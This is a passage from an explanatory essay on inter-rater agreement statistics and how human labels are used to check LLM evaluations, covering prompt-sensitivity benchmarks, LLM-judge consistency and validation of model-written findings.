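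Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to avoid kappa, and the ratings support their claim that the sampled data looked plausible. The ratings are weaker evidence that the raters would recognise implausible data, because the raters saw so little of it. Including some histories with deliberate errors, such as a person buying lunch in two cities at once, would have tested this.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 practising managers to rate a model's business advice in ten scenarios, scoring four qualities from 1 to 5. For each of the 120 possible pairs of managers, the researchers calculated a Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two people rank the same items. The average was only 0.158, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

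Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting expert panels to agree. That may be part of the explanation, but the managers' scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, with averages between 4.45 and 4.66 for the four qualities. Scores like these can produce a low correlation even when raters mostly agree. For example, if two managers each give nine pieces of advice a 5 and one a 4, but choose different ones for the 4, they agree on eight out of ten, yet their correlation is −0.11. The researchers mention this ceiling effect for only one of the four qualities, in a comparison with an LLM judge, but it could have lowered the correlations between managers too.

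When people rate everything highly, a low correlation among them therefore shows that their individual ratings are a poor basis for ranking the advice from best to worst. The raters may still have similar opinions of the advice.

### One rater or the average of ten

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between items. For a single rater, the formula is

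item variation ÷ (item variation + rater variation)

Here, "rater variation" covers both differences in strictness and ordinary slips. Averaging the ratings of *k* people divides the rater variation by *k*, so the ICC of the average is

item variation ÷ (item variation + rater variation ÷ *k*)

If item variation is 4 and rater variation is 1, a single rating has an ICC of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, and the average of ten ratings has an ICC of 4 ÷ 4.1 = 0.98. The ICC is higher for the average because the raters' individual quirks mostly cancel out, not because the raters agree with each other more.

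To estimate these quantities from real ratings, researchers calculate mean squares, which measure how far averages lie from each other. The previous section had an example in which one rater gave two summaries a 4 and a 2, and a stricter rater gave them a 3 and a 1. The mean square for summaries (*S*) is 4, the mean square for raters (*R*) is 1, and the mean square for whatever is left over (*E*) is 0, because the second rater is exactly one point stricter each time. With *n* summaries and *k* raters, the two versions of the ICC are:

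- One rater: (*S* − *E*) ÷ (*S* + (*k* − 1)*E* + *k*(*R* − *E*) ÷ *n*) = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80
- Average of *k* raters: (*S* − *E*) ÷ (*S* + (*R* − *E*) ÷ *n*) = 4 ÷ 4.5 = 0.89

Researchers often write these as ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,*k*). Both count differences in strictness between raters as error. Another version leaves these differences out and would give 1 here, since both raters put the summaries in the same order and the same distance apart. That version is often more relevant if every rater sees both conditions, because a strict rater lowers both conditions' scores equally.

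The questionnaire results for Fu and colleagues' science articles show how much averaging ratings can matter. Krippendorff's alpha, which describes agreement between individual readers, was between 0.781 and 0.803 for the three main measures. ICC(2,*k*), which describes how reliable the readers' average is, was between 0.973 and 0.976. The study had 540 questionnaires for 54 combinations of reader group, subject and system, or ten for each.

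A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, converts the reliability of one rater, *r*, into that of an average of *k*:

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *k* = 10, an *r* of 0.781 becomes 0.973 and an *r* of 0.803 becomes 0.976. These are the ICCs that Fu and colleagues published, so the two sets of numbers contain much the same information. A reader who saw only the 0.97 might think the participants gave nearly identical ratings.

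Even the alpha values seem surprisingly high for questions about taste, and they are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. A separate agreement measure implies that different people's ratings of the same article had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the scale from 0 to 5. For alpha to be about 0.8, the averages for the 54 combinations would need a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points. But when the researchers average over subjects, every system's score in every reader group lies between 3.2 and 4.0. These figures are consistent only if the articles on artificial intelligence, biology and medicine got very different ratings.

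Averaging also makes the managers' correlation of 0.158 less concerning. If we treat it as the reliability of one manager's ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.75 for the average of all 16. An LLM judge compared with the panel's average is therefore measured against a much more reliable standard than one manager compared with another.

### Where 0.61 and 0.80 come from

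Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word such as "substantial", usually taken from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect, but acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary. Ozturk Birim and colleagues use this scale to describe agreement among the three experts who checked their test scenarios, which had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.731.

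The other common thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis, in which people sort texts or images into categories. He recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) classifies values from 0.67 to 0.79 as moderate agreement and lower values as low. A coefficient of 0.65 is therefore "low" on this scale, although it would be "substantial" on the other.

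One objection to both scales is that a coefficient depends on the items as well as the raters. The two invented raters who were right 95 per cent of the time had "almost perfect" agreement when half the summaries were good and only "moderate" agreement when most were.

*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) shows how much agreement can depend on the question and the subject. Raters judged what sentences conveyed about politicians and social groups. For Donald Trump, alpha was 0.67 on trust but 0.38 on competence. For groups such as women or environmentalists, it never exceeded 0.41 and was sometimes below 0.30. The paper suggests that people share a clearer understanding of a famous individual than of a varied group. The sentences about Trump may also have been more extreme in both directions, which would raise alpha even if the raters were no more careful.

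Using a single cut-off also ignores the margin of error. Fu and colleagues' alpha for how well articles matched their readers' mental capacity was 0.781, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.742 to 0.816. It would make little sense to reject those ratings for falling below 0.80 but accept them if another sample of articles had given 0.805, which is within that interval.

How much agreement is necessary depends on how the researcher will use the ratings. If each label will go into a dataset as the correct answer for one text, low agreement means that many labels would change with a different rater, so Krippendorff's strict rule is sensible. If the researcher only needs the average of many ratings, a much lower coefficient may be enough.

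*Investigating Correlations of Inter-coder Agreement and Machine Annotation Performance* (2019) applied Krippendorff's rule to labels for images from historical videos. Only the experts' labels for people in the images passed. The researchers still judged the non-experts' labels good enough for the people the experts had labelled reliably.

When checking an automated finding, it makes more sense to work out how many ratings the comparison needs than to aim for an agreement score of 0.61 or 0.80. For example, if a single rater's reliability is 0.2, averaging 16 ratings per item would give a reliability of 0.80.

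### When raters share a mistake

Raters can agree and still be wrong. Two people who haven't read the article may both accept a summary that gets a key fact backwards because the summary is clear and well written. If they consistently judge summaries this way, they could agree perfectly. Instructions can also inflate agreement. Raters told to prefer the shorter of two summaries will agree almost every time, but this shows only that they can tell which one is shorter.

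Readers who answered Fu and colleagues' questionnaire largely agreed on which articles seemed reliable. Trust and credibility had the second-highest agreement of its ten more detailed measures, with an alpha of 0.816. But most of the readers probably couldn't check the science, so their agreement is good evidence of how trustworthy the articles seemed and almost no evidence of whether they were correct.

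To measure accuracy as well as agreement, researchers need some items with known answers. Ozturk Birim and colleagues knew the answers because they had written particular kinds of ambiguity into their business scenarios. Three experts then tried to identify these in a sample of 15 tasks. The strongest agreement (a kappa of 0.800) was between the most accurate expert (93.3 per cent) and the least accurate (80.0 per cent). With so few tasks, that could easily be a coincidence, but it shows why strong agreement between two raters doesn't identify them as the best.

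### When raters disagree but the groups differ

Low agreement doesn't rule out a real difference between conditions either. Suppose 200 people each compare a summary from prompt A with one from prompt B, and two people judge each of the 100 pairs. Each person has a 60 per cent chance of preferring A's summary, whatever the article. On average, A gets 120 votes and B gets 80. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. But two people who see the same pair agree 52 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.

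This happens because kappa measures whether raters agree on individual articles more often than their overall preferences would produce by chance. Kappa would be high if raters agreed that A was better for some articles and B for others. Here, A has the same advantage on every article, so knowing one rater's choice on an article doesn't help predict the other's. Liu and colleagues found a similar result in their study of news summaries, where agreement was close to chance among both crowd workers and experts, even though both groups preferred the same model overall.

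Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) make this argument about their own data in *When to Call an Apple Red*. They studied whether people and AI models follow the rules they state for naming colours. The 173 human participants looked at partly coloured line drawings and decided whether each object was white or, for example, red. They also used a slider from 0 to 100 to state what percentage of an object should be coloured before it counts as that colour. Some answered this question before seeing the drawings, and others afterwards.

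People who answered first gave an average threshold of 60.05 per cent, compared with 51.84 per cent for people who answered last. A difference that large would be unlikely if the order had no effect (p = 0.024). But individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 22.67 and 20.99 points. For agreement among people who had received the same set of drawings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.063 and the ICC for a single rater was −0.079.

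Nemitz and colleagues argue that low agreement is to be expected, because the slider records a personal rule and has no correct answer. They say their claim requires a stable group average, not agreement among individuals. This argument is sound. The wide spread of individual answers makes the group averages less precise, but the statistical test already accounts for this.

The low coefficients also have a simpler explanation. To calculate them, the researchers treated the 37 sets of drawings as the items and the people who saw each set as its raters. All the sets contained a similar mixture of objects and shapes, so there was little reason to expect a higher threshold from one set than from another. Without real differences between items, alpha will be near 0 even if everyone gives almost the same answer. If every participant had chosen a threshold between 59 and 61, alpha could still have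 been 0.063.

The difference between the groups is less certain than Nemitz and colleagues suggest when they call the pattern "well-powered and stable". Their published statistics imply about 73 people in each group, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 15 percentage points for the difference. The order of the questions probably affects the answers, but the true effect could be very small.

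A low agreement coefficient can come from raters' mistakes as well as from differences of opinion. Raters can reasonably differ about where red begins, but not about whether a summary gives the wrong date. If they disagree about the date, some of them are wrong, and the researcher should find out why before averaging their answers. Mistakes that fall mainly on one prompt's summaries distort the comparison between prompts however many people rate them, just as they do with an automatic scorer.

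## Human labels as a test of prompt sensitivity

Patel and colleagues gave models extra information that should have improved their headlines, but most research on prompt sensitivity tests changes that should make no difference, such as rewording an instruction or numbering the answer options instead of lettering them. If the score changes anyway, someone who reads the answers can tell whether they got worse or the scorer failed to recognise good ones.

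In 2025, Hua and colleagues used human labels to test prompt sensitivity and concluded that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scorers. Their labels support that conclusion for average scores, but also show that many individual answers changed with the prompt.

### One question, twelve templates

The study covered seven models and six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Three are multiple choice. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA contain school-level science questions, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level ones. The models wrote their own answers to the other three, which contain questions about stories and film scripts (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

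For each benchmark, the researchers prepared 12 templates of fixed wording to put around each question. One multiple-choice template contains an instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". Another has numbered options and ends with "Response:". Some of the NarrativeQA templates imitate a game show or a crime novel. The models always output the most probable next word, so repeated runs should give the same answer, and any changes should come from the template.

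The researchers scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the older method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its choice, without using a written answer. A template that leads the model to begin with "I have chosen" probably makes this method less reliable, because the model would no longer write a bare letter next. For NarrativeQA, a program counts the words that the model's answer shares with the answer key, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the key has "50 years". The second method used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer and decided whether the two answers matched.

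The choice of scorer greatly affected how sensitive one model, Gemma-2 9B, appeared to be to prompt wording. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy under the older method ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

Rankings of models also became more stable. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond. The paper also reports 0.90 for GPQA-Diamond, but that figure includes three commercial models that have no scores under the older method. If those models are clearly stronger, they will rank above the others under any template, so the rise from 0.15 to 0.90 is partly due to adding them.

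As an alternative to an LLM judge, Hua and colleagues used a program for MATH that simplifies mathematical expressions and can recognise two forms of the same answer. Rankings based on this program were about as stable as those based on the judge, with correlations of 0.959 and 0.965.

### What three students found

The judge's own mistakes could have depended on the template. Hua and colleagues got similar results on ARC-Challenge with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, but two judges can share a bias. They therefore recruited three undergraduates who did not know the paper's topic.

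For each benchmark, the researchers sampled 50 questions and collected one model's answers under all 12 templates. Three students each labelled all 3,600 answers, for a total of 10,800 labels. They compared each answer with the correct one and marked it right or wrong, counting ambiguous answers as wrong. Each student spent about six hours, or six seconds per answer, which seems enough for most short answers.

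The students' majority verdict matched the judge's closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 over all the answers. On OpenbookQA, they matched on all 600 answers. On the other two multiple-choice benchmarks, kappa was about 0.98, so accuracy under each template would have been almost the same if people had done the scoring. The match was weakest on NarrativeQA (0.67), where the students also agreed least with each other, probably because it is harder to decide whether a freely worded phrase matches the answer key.

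The researchers then used Fleiss' kappa, which normally measures agreement among raters beyond chance, to measure agreement among the 12 templates. For each question, a template's "rating" was the students' verdict on the answer the model gave under that template. A high kappa therefore means that a question answered correctly under one template was usually answered correctly under the others, not that the students agreed with each other.

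Suppose the model gets a question right under 11 templates and wrong under one. The 12 templates form 66 pairs, and the verdicts differ in the 11 pairs that include the odd template, so 83 per cent of pairs agree. The question counts as mostly stable when we compute kappa, but as changed when we check whether all 12 verdicts are the same.

| Benchmark | Model labelled | Questions whose verdict changed, out of 50 | Kappa across templates | Kappa among students |
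|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 17 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The verdict on whether an answer was correct stayed the same across templates for 73 per cent of the 300 questions, and changed at least once for the other 80 or so. On GPQA-Diamond, it changed for almost half the questions. These changes make it hard to accept Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

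Requiring the same verdict under all 12 templates is strict, and with 100 templates the verdict would change at least once on even more questions. Kappa allows a less strict test. Chance disagreement between two right-or-wrong verdicts cannot exceed 50 per cent, so a kappa of 0.67 means that two randomly chosen templates gave different verdicts on at most 16 per cent of the GPQA-Diamond questions. For the six benchmarks together, the limit is about 9 per cent.

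The overall kappa behind that figure is 0.81, higher than the value for any single benchmark. Mixing easy and hard benchmarks raises kappa without making any answer more stable, so the values for individual benchmarks are a better guide.

Some of the 80 changes may not be effects of wording. On NarrativeQA, the students may have judged similar answers differently. On MATH, the worked examples in the prompt changed along with the template. Neither explanation works well for GPQA-Diamond, where the students agreed closely and the prompts contained no worked examples. Those questions are very difficult, and if a model is close to guessing, a small change in the prompt may change its answer.

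### Stable averages with unstable answers

A model's average accuracy can stay the same across prompt templates while its answers change. Suppose a model gets 30 of 50 questions right under each of two templates, with only 25 questions in common. Its accuracy is 60 per cent both times, but switching from the first template to the second changes five answers from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

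Something similar seems to have happened on ARC-Challenge. Gemma-2 got about 90 per cent of the questions right, and at that accuracy a kappa of 0.77 implies that two templates give different verdicts on about 4 per cent of questions, or about 50 of the 1,172 in the full test. If chance decides which template gets each of those 50 right, their total scores will typically differ by about seven questions, or 0.6 percentage points.

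Hua and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 0.005, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.7 points between two templates. We would expect roughly this difference if dozens of answers changed and the changes mostly cancelled out, so it does not show that individual answers were stable.

Cancelling is enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two models scores higher on average, but it doesn't help a person who asks one question and relies on the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 136 groups of four related prompts that people find easy, and found a similar gap. Given several tries, its 18 models could solve almost all of the prompts, but their answers varied considerably between tries and between slightly different versions of a prompt. The inconsistency was mainly in basic visual perception, so it may be less common in text-only questions.

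The students' labels also cannot confirm the claim about rankings. Ranking models requires comparing at least two on the same questions, but the labels cover only Gemma-2 on three benchmarks and only GPT-4.1-mini on the other three.

### Does Brittlebench contradict this?

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that changes to prompts that preserve the meaning of the question could lower a model's average accuracy by about 21 percentage points. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases.

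While Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question, Romanou and colleagues mostly changed the question itself. They added typos or stray spaces, deleted small words, put five quotation marks at each end, added a persona or an emotional phrase, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table gives results for four of their eight main models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the largest drop, in percentage points, within a group of changes.

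| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Under paraphrasing, the closest match to the templates in the earlier study, scores fell by at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models. GPT-5 is a real exception, and the paper does not establish why. Rankings also held up better under paraphrasing (correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original order) than under padding with quotation marks or blank lines (0.63 to 0.67). Both studies mostly found that average scores are fairly stable under ordinary rewording.

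The typo test made questions much harder to read, because each word had a 50 per cent chance of getting a typo by default. Three experts checked samples of the riskiest changes, and an LLM judge found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed for the answer. These checks indicate that the correct answers stayed the same, but nobody measured how well people answered the altered questions, so we don't know whether people would find those answers as easily.

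To check the paraphrases, Romanou and colleagues asked three experts to rate them from 1 to 5. Because about 98 per cent of the ratings were 4 or 5, the researchers made about 5 per cent of the items deliberately bad paraphrases to see whether the experts would mark them down. Agreement between the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.836.

No human rater checked the models' answers in this way. The models could reason freely but had to put their final letter inside a marker, and a program read only that letter. This is less rigid than comparing probabilities, but it can still miss a correct answer given outside the marker. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1 to 10.7 per cent. Random guessing would score roughly 20 to 25 per cent, so the program probably found no usable letter in many of the replies. The model may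 have failed to follow the format, so the score does not show that it no longer knew the answers. Human labels for a few hundred of those replies would help to distinguish formatting failures from wrong answers.

Other failures in *Brittlebench* were clearly not scoring errors. In a programming test, the researchers split words in the prompt, and models copied the stray spaces into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number". A person could still recognise the intended logic, but the code failed to run.

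### Comparing the two studies on single answers

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers occurs within questions. If a model answers a question correctly under a share *q* of the prompts, the variation for that question is *q*(1 − *q*). It is 0 if every verdict is the same and largest if half are right. The researchers average this over all questions and divide by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's overall accuracy:

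brittleness = average of *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

A result of 0 means that changing the prompt never changes a verdict, while 1 means that no question is consistently easier than another and all the variation comes from differences between prompts. Because the researchers ran each prompt only once, any randomness in the model's output also counts as brittleness.

This measure is closely related to Fleiss' kappa, which Hua and colleagues use. With 12 templates, brittleness equals (1 − kappa) × 11 ÷ 12. The students' verdicts give a brittleness of 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and 19 to 25 per cent on the other five benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues found a brittleness of about 50 per cent for most open models and more than 25 per cent for the commercial ones.

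The figures are not directly comparable, because the models and the prompt changes differed, but they suggest the two papers disagree less than their conclusions imply. When people judged the answers, changing the template still accounted for a fifth to almost a third of the variation. Hua and colleagues were right that poor scoring had exaggerated changes in average accuracy, but they did not show that wording hardly affects individual answers.

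### Rewording the judge's instructions

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so using one may introduce a new source of prompt sensitivity. *JudgeSense* (2026) raises this point about Hua and colleagues' solution and argues that researchers should measure how much a judge's verdicts change with its prompt. The students' labels matched the judge's verdicts so well that they largely resolve this concern for comparing short answers with a key. They don't show how a judge would behave on a vaguer task, such as deciding whether a reply is interesting.

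In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five judge models on a range of tasks. For each task, they took an existing judging prompt and had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings. They then measured the agreement among each judge's ratings across the five prompts. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.40, ranging from 0.26 for the general quality of a reply in a conversation to 0.69 for whether the evidence supports an answer. The paper's text also gives a lower figure of 0.24, which does not match the average in its main table.

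For comparison, the researchers gave the judges the same prompt five times and got a kappa of 0.89. They had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, almost to zero. At a temperature of 0.7, the same test gave a kappa of 0.39. A researcher who runs a judge at that setting may therefore see as much disagreement from repeating a prompt as from rewording it.

Some of the rewordings changed the task. One prompt for rating general quality lists accuracy, depth and creativity among its criteria, while another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A careful person could reasonably give different scores under these two prompts. Leaving out the general quality task raises the average kappa only to 0.41, so that task doesn't explain the overall result. Smaller changes in meaning may matter too, since a difficult sentence can be "understandable" without being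 "easy to comprehend".

The study also shows that more consistent single verdicts do not always produce more stable average results. When judges rated the general quality of replies on a scale from 1 to 10, kappa was only 0.28, but in one test of this task with everyday conversations, all five prompts ranked four models in the same order. Judges were more consistent about whether answers were correct (0.47), yet in a test of that task, models changed rank in 43 per cent of the comparisons between prompts. Perhaps the four models were closer together on correctness, so a few changed verdicts were enough to reorder them.

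Subasic and colleagues recommend using several prompts and keeping a score only if more than half of them produce it. On one dataset, this gave a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, compared with 0.54 for the average of all five scores. But the method leaves out items with no majority score, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers filled these gaps with averages, the correlation was 0.61 on that dataset, but on the other two it was slightly lower than with simple averaging.

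### Are people more consistent?

A kappa of 0.40 is easier to interpret if we know how much rewording the instructions changes people's ratings. Subasic and colleagues recruited 10 annotators through a freelancer agency and gave them the reworded prompts as instructions. At least three people rated each of the 650 examples. Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, twice the average for the LLM judges. The researchers treat this as the consistency a judge should reach to replace people.

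The baseline is less firm than it looks. The paper gives four measures of human agreement, and they range from 0.63 to 0.80:

| Measure | Human agreement |
|---|---|
| Identical ratings | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs | 0.71 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 |

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha usually give similar results for the same unordered categories, so a gap of 0.17 needs an explanation. The paper doesn't give one, though the alpha may treat the ratings as numbers. It also doesn't explain how all four measures were "normalized to 0–1". A common method is to add 1 to a coefficient and divide by 2. If the researchers did that, a reported kappa of 0.80 would be 0.60 on the original scale, and people's lead over the judges would be half as large, unless the judges' figures also need converting.

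Another difference is that the human figures apparently compare different people, while the figures for LLM judges compare one model with itself under different prompts. People differ in their opinions as well as in how they read the instructions, which should lower their agreement. The comparison is unfair to people in that respect, which makes their higher score more impressive.

In other respects, people may have had an easier task than the judges. The prompts that the paper labels as belonging to the user study all ask how much of a reference answer's information another answer conveys, which is more concrete than asking whether a reply is interesting. The judges did no better than usual on a similar task, with an average kappa of 0.39, but the researchers also reworded the introductory description of the judge's role in their prompts. That description stayed the same in the user study's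 prompts.

The most important missing figure is the annotators' kappa when their instructions were identical. If it was also 0.80, the rewording had no visible effect on them, but if it was 0.95, the effect was considerable. Subasic and colleagues instead cite two older annotation projects, where they report that rewording lowered kappa by about 0.09 and 0.11. Those projects involved other people and other tasks, so they can't show how well these annotators would have agreed under identical instructions.

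All five authors work for Upwork, which runs an online marketplace for freelancers. A finding that people are more consistent than LLM judges could help its business, so the result should be checked by an independent study with a clearer baseline. It shouldn't be dismissed on these grounds, especially since the paper also proposes a way to make LLM judges more reliable.

### Rewording instructions for people

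In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked people and five open models to rate how offensive some texts were and to identify the emotion in others. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variations. Some variations were minor, such as adding "or" before the last label or introducing a typo. Others replaced the labels, added definitions or asked for a confidence score.

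For every text and instruction, the researchers collected answers from ten people and 100 answers from each model. Each person saw only one version of the instruction for a task. The researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the distribution of answers under each variation differed from the distribution under the basic instruction.

The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Most of the human figure is probably noise from having only ten answers per text, so the difference doesn't show that people were more sensitive. If a population is evenly split over whether a text is offensive, one group of ten may split 6 to 4 and another 4 to 6, even with identical instructions. Even changing a conjunction, the smallest kind of edit, produced a divergence of 0.31 or 0.32 for people, compared with at most 0.10 for any model.

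The variation in divergence between instructions is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the type of change mattered much more for models. Li and colleagues concluded that people are sensitive to some changes, particularly new labels, but are less affected than models by typos and a reversed list of labels.

Those two changes also affected people's answers. In statistical tests, 8 of the 18 variations changed people's answers by more than chance would predict, including reversing the labels in the offensiveness task and misspelling a label in the emotion task. Telling people to be careful also changed their answers in the emotion task, although it barely affected the models.

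Even these tests may overstate the effect on people. They treat answers to different texts as independent, but each person labelled 20 texts. One unusually strict person could shift the results for all 20, a problem that Steen and Markert demonstrated with summaries. Each instruction also had its own group of people, so an apparent effect of the instructions could come from differences between the groups.

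A better baseline would have the same people rate the same texts twice, far enough apart for them to forget their first answers. Half would get identical instructions both times, and the other half would get a reworded version the second time. If people repeat 85 per cent of their answers with identical instructions and 80 per cent with reworded ones, the rewording accounts for about five percentage points. Researchers could put an LLM judge through the same test at the temperature they normally use. Subasic and colleagues may already have some of the human data for this. They took care that no annotator rated an item under two different instructions back to back, which implies that some annotators rated the same item under both.

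## Checking findings that a model has written in words

Some tools report a finding as a sentence, such as "Model 2 hedges more than Model 1", instead of a score. With most of these tools, researchers collect outputs from two models and show a sample to a language model, which proposes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another model then tests the hypothesis, usually on outputs held back for the purpose. People check part of this process, but rarely all of it.

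Raters can check a finding written in words by judging whether it is true of the texts, or by trying to use it to tell the two sources apart.

### Is the sentence true of the texts?

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built a system called D5 that describes how two collections of text differ. GPT-3 proposes about 60 short phrases that can be true or false of a single text, such as "mentions lack of legroom". A smaller model, trained on crowd workers' answers, then decides whether each phrase is true of each text. The score for a phrase is

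validity = average truth in collection A − average truth in collection B

If a phrase is true of 30 per cent of the texts in A and 14 per cent of those in B, its validity is 0.16.

For the human check, three crowd workers rated how certain they were that a phrase was true of a text, and the researchers put the average ratings into the same formula. The workers' texts came from the half of each collection that the system had not used to propose or test its phrases.

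The system produced 3,296 findings. Testing just 21 of them with people cost about $1,500, and 13 passed a statistical test designed to keep the expected share of false findings below 10 per cent. This doesn't mean that 13 in 21 of all the findings would pass, because the researchers had hand-picked relevant examples that seemed likely to succeed. The paper's main text describes five of the 13:

| Finding | Validity from people | Validity from the model |
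|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigrants argue for fair treatment more often than Trump's | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Trump's speeches call illegal immigrants criminals more often than Obama's | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Texts that one classifier got wrong and another got right more often have an informal tone | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mention lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada | 0.16 | 0.38 |
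| Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's | 0.08 | 0.11 |

People confirmed the direction of all five differences, but the differences they found were on average less than half as large as the model's estimates. Selection may explain part of the gap, since phrases chosen because they looked promising are more likely to be ones the model overrated. Careless answers from crowd workers could also have made the differences look smaller.

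A finding can be true but useless. If a researcher asks how the style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" is true by definition but doesn't describe style. Zhong and colleagues therefore had three of the paper's authors rate the relevance of 400 hypotheses from 0 to 2. The raters didn't know whether GPT-3 had been given the researcher's goal. Hypotheses written with the goal averaged 1.68, and those written without it averaged 1.20. Agreement between the raters was only moderate (a kappa of 0.56), but each rater gave clearly higher ratings to the hypotheses written with the goal.

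### How a vague sentence passes

Suppose a tool compares the summaries that prompts A and B produce for 40 news articles, and reports that "Prompt B's summaries give the reader useful context." Raters accept this sentence for 36 of prompt B's 40 summaries. Their ratings don't show a difference between the prompts, because almost any competent summary gives some useful context, and the raters would have accepted the sentence for 36 of prompt A's summaries too.

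A more specific sentence might be "Prompt B's summaries include steps readers can take next." Raters judge that 24 summaries from prompt B and 6 from prompt A include such steps.

| Sentence | True under B | True under A | Validity | Correct guesses about which summary is B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives useful context | 90% | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Says what readers can do next | 60% | 15% | 0.45 | 72.5% |

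The vague sentence scores higher if raters see only prompt B's summaries, but it doesn't help tell the prompts apart. Asking whether a sentence is true therefore shows that it is vague only if raters answer for both sources, as they did for D5. In the last column, a rater sees one randomly chosen summary from each prompt and picks the one that fits the sentence, guessing if both or neither fit. With yes-or-no judgements, the expected share of correct picks is (1 + validity) ÷ 2.

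The legroom phrase in the D5 results had a validity of 0.16. By the formula, someone who used it to guess which of two reviews was about the low-cost airline would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

When raters test a finding by using it to tell sources apart, the finding can pass even if part of it is false. Suppose the finding is "Prompt B's summaries address the reader as 'you' and contain more errors." Raters can pick out prompt B's summaries by the word "you" alone, so they would have to check the claim about errors separately.

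### Sentences that GPT-2 and the brain handle differently

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, applied D5's method to brain recordings. People had read chapters of a Harry Potter novel while a scanner measured the magnetic fields their brains produced. The researchers used the internal activity of a language model, GPT-2 XL, to predict the brain's response to each word. They then compared 100 well-predicted sentences with the 100 worst-predicted ones, which they call divergent. High-ranking hypotheses were that the divergent sentences were more emotionally intense, contained more conflict or had more complex grammar.

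Ten people then checked 20 hypotheses, the system's ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked, in 1,400 trials. In each trial, a person saw a hypothesis and two sentences, one from each set, and chose the sentence that fitted the hypothesis better.

| Hypotheses | Divergent sentence fits better | Both fit equally | Well-predicted sentence fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-ranked | 377 (53%) | 122 (17%) | 209 (30%) |
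| Ten lowest-ranked | 336 (49%) | 159 (23%) | 196 (28%) |

The two rows differ by more than chance would predict (p = 0.024), and Zhou and colleagues treat this as validation. But the rows differ mainly in their share of ties. When participants did choose a sentence, the ranking had little effect on which one they chose. They picked the divergent sentence 64 per cent of the time for the highest-ranked hypotheses and 63 per cent for the lowest-ranked.

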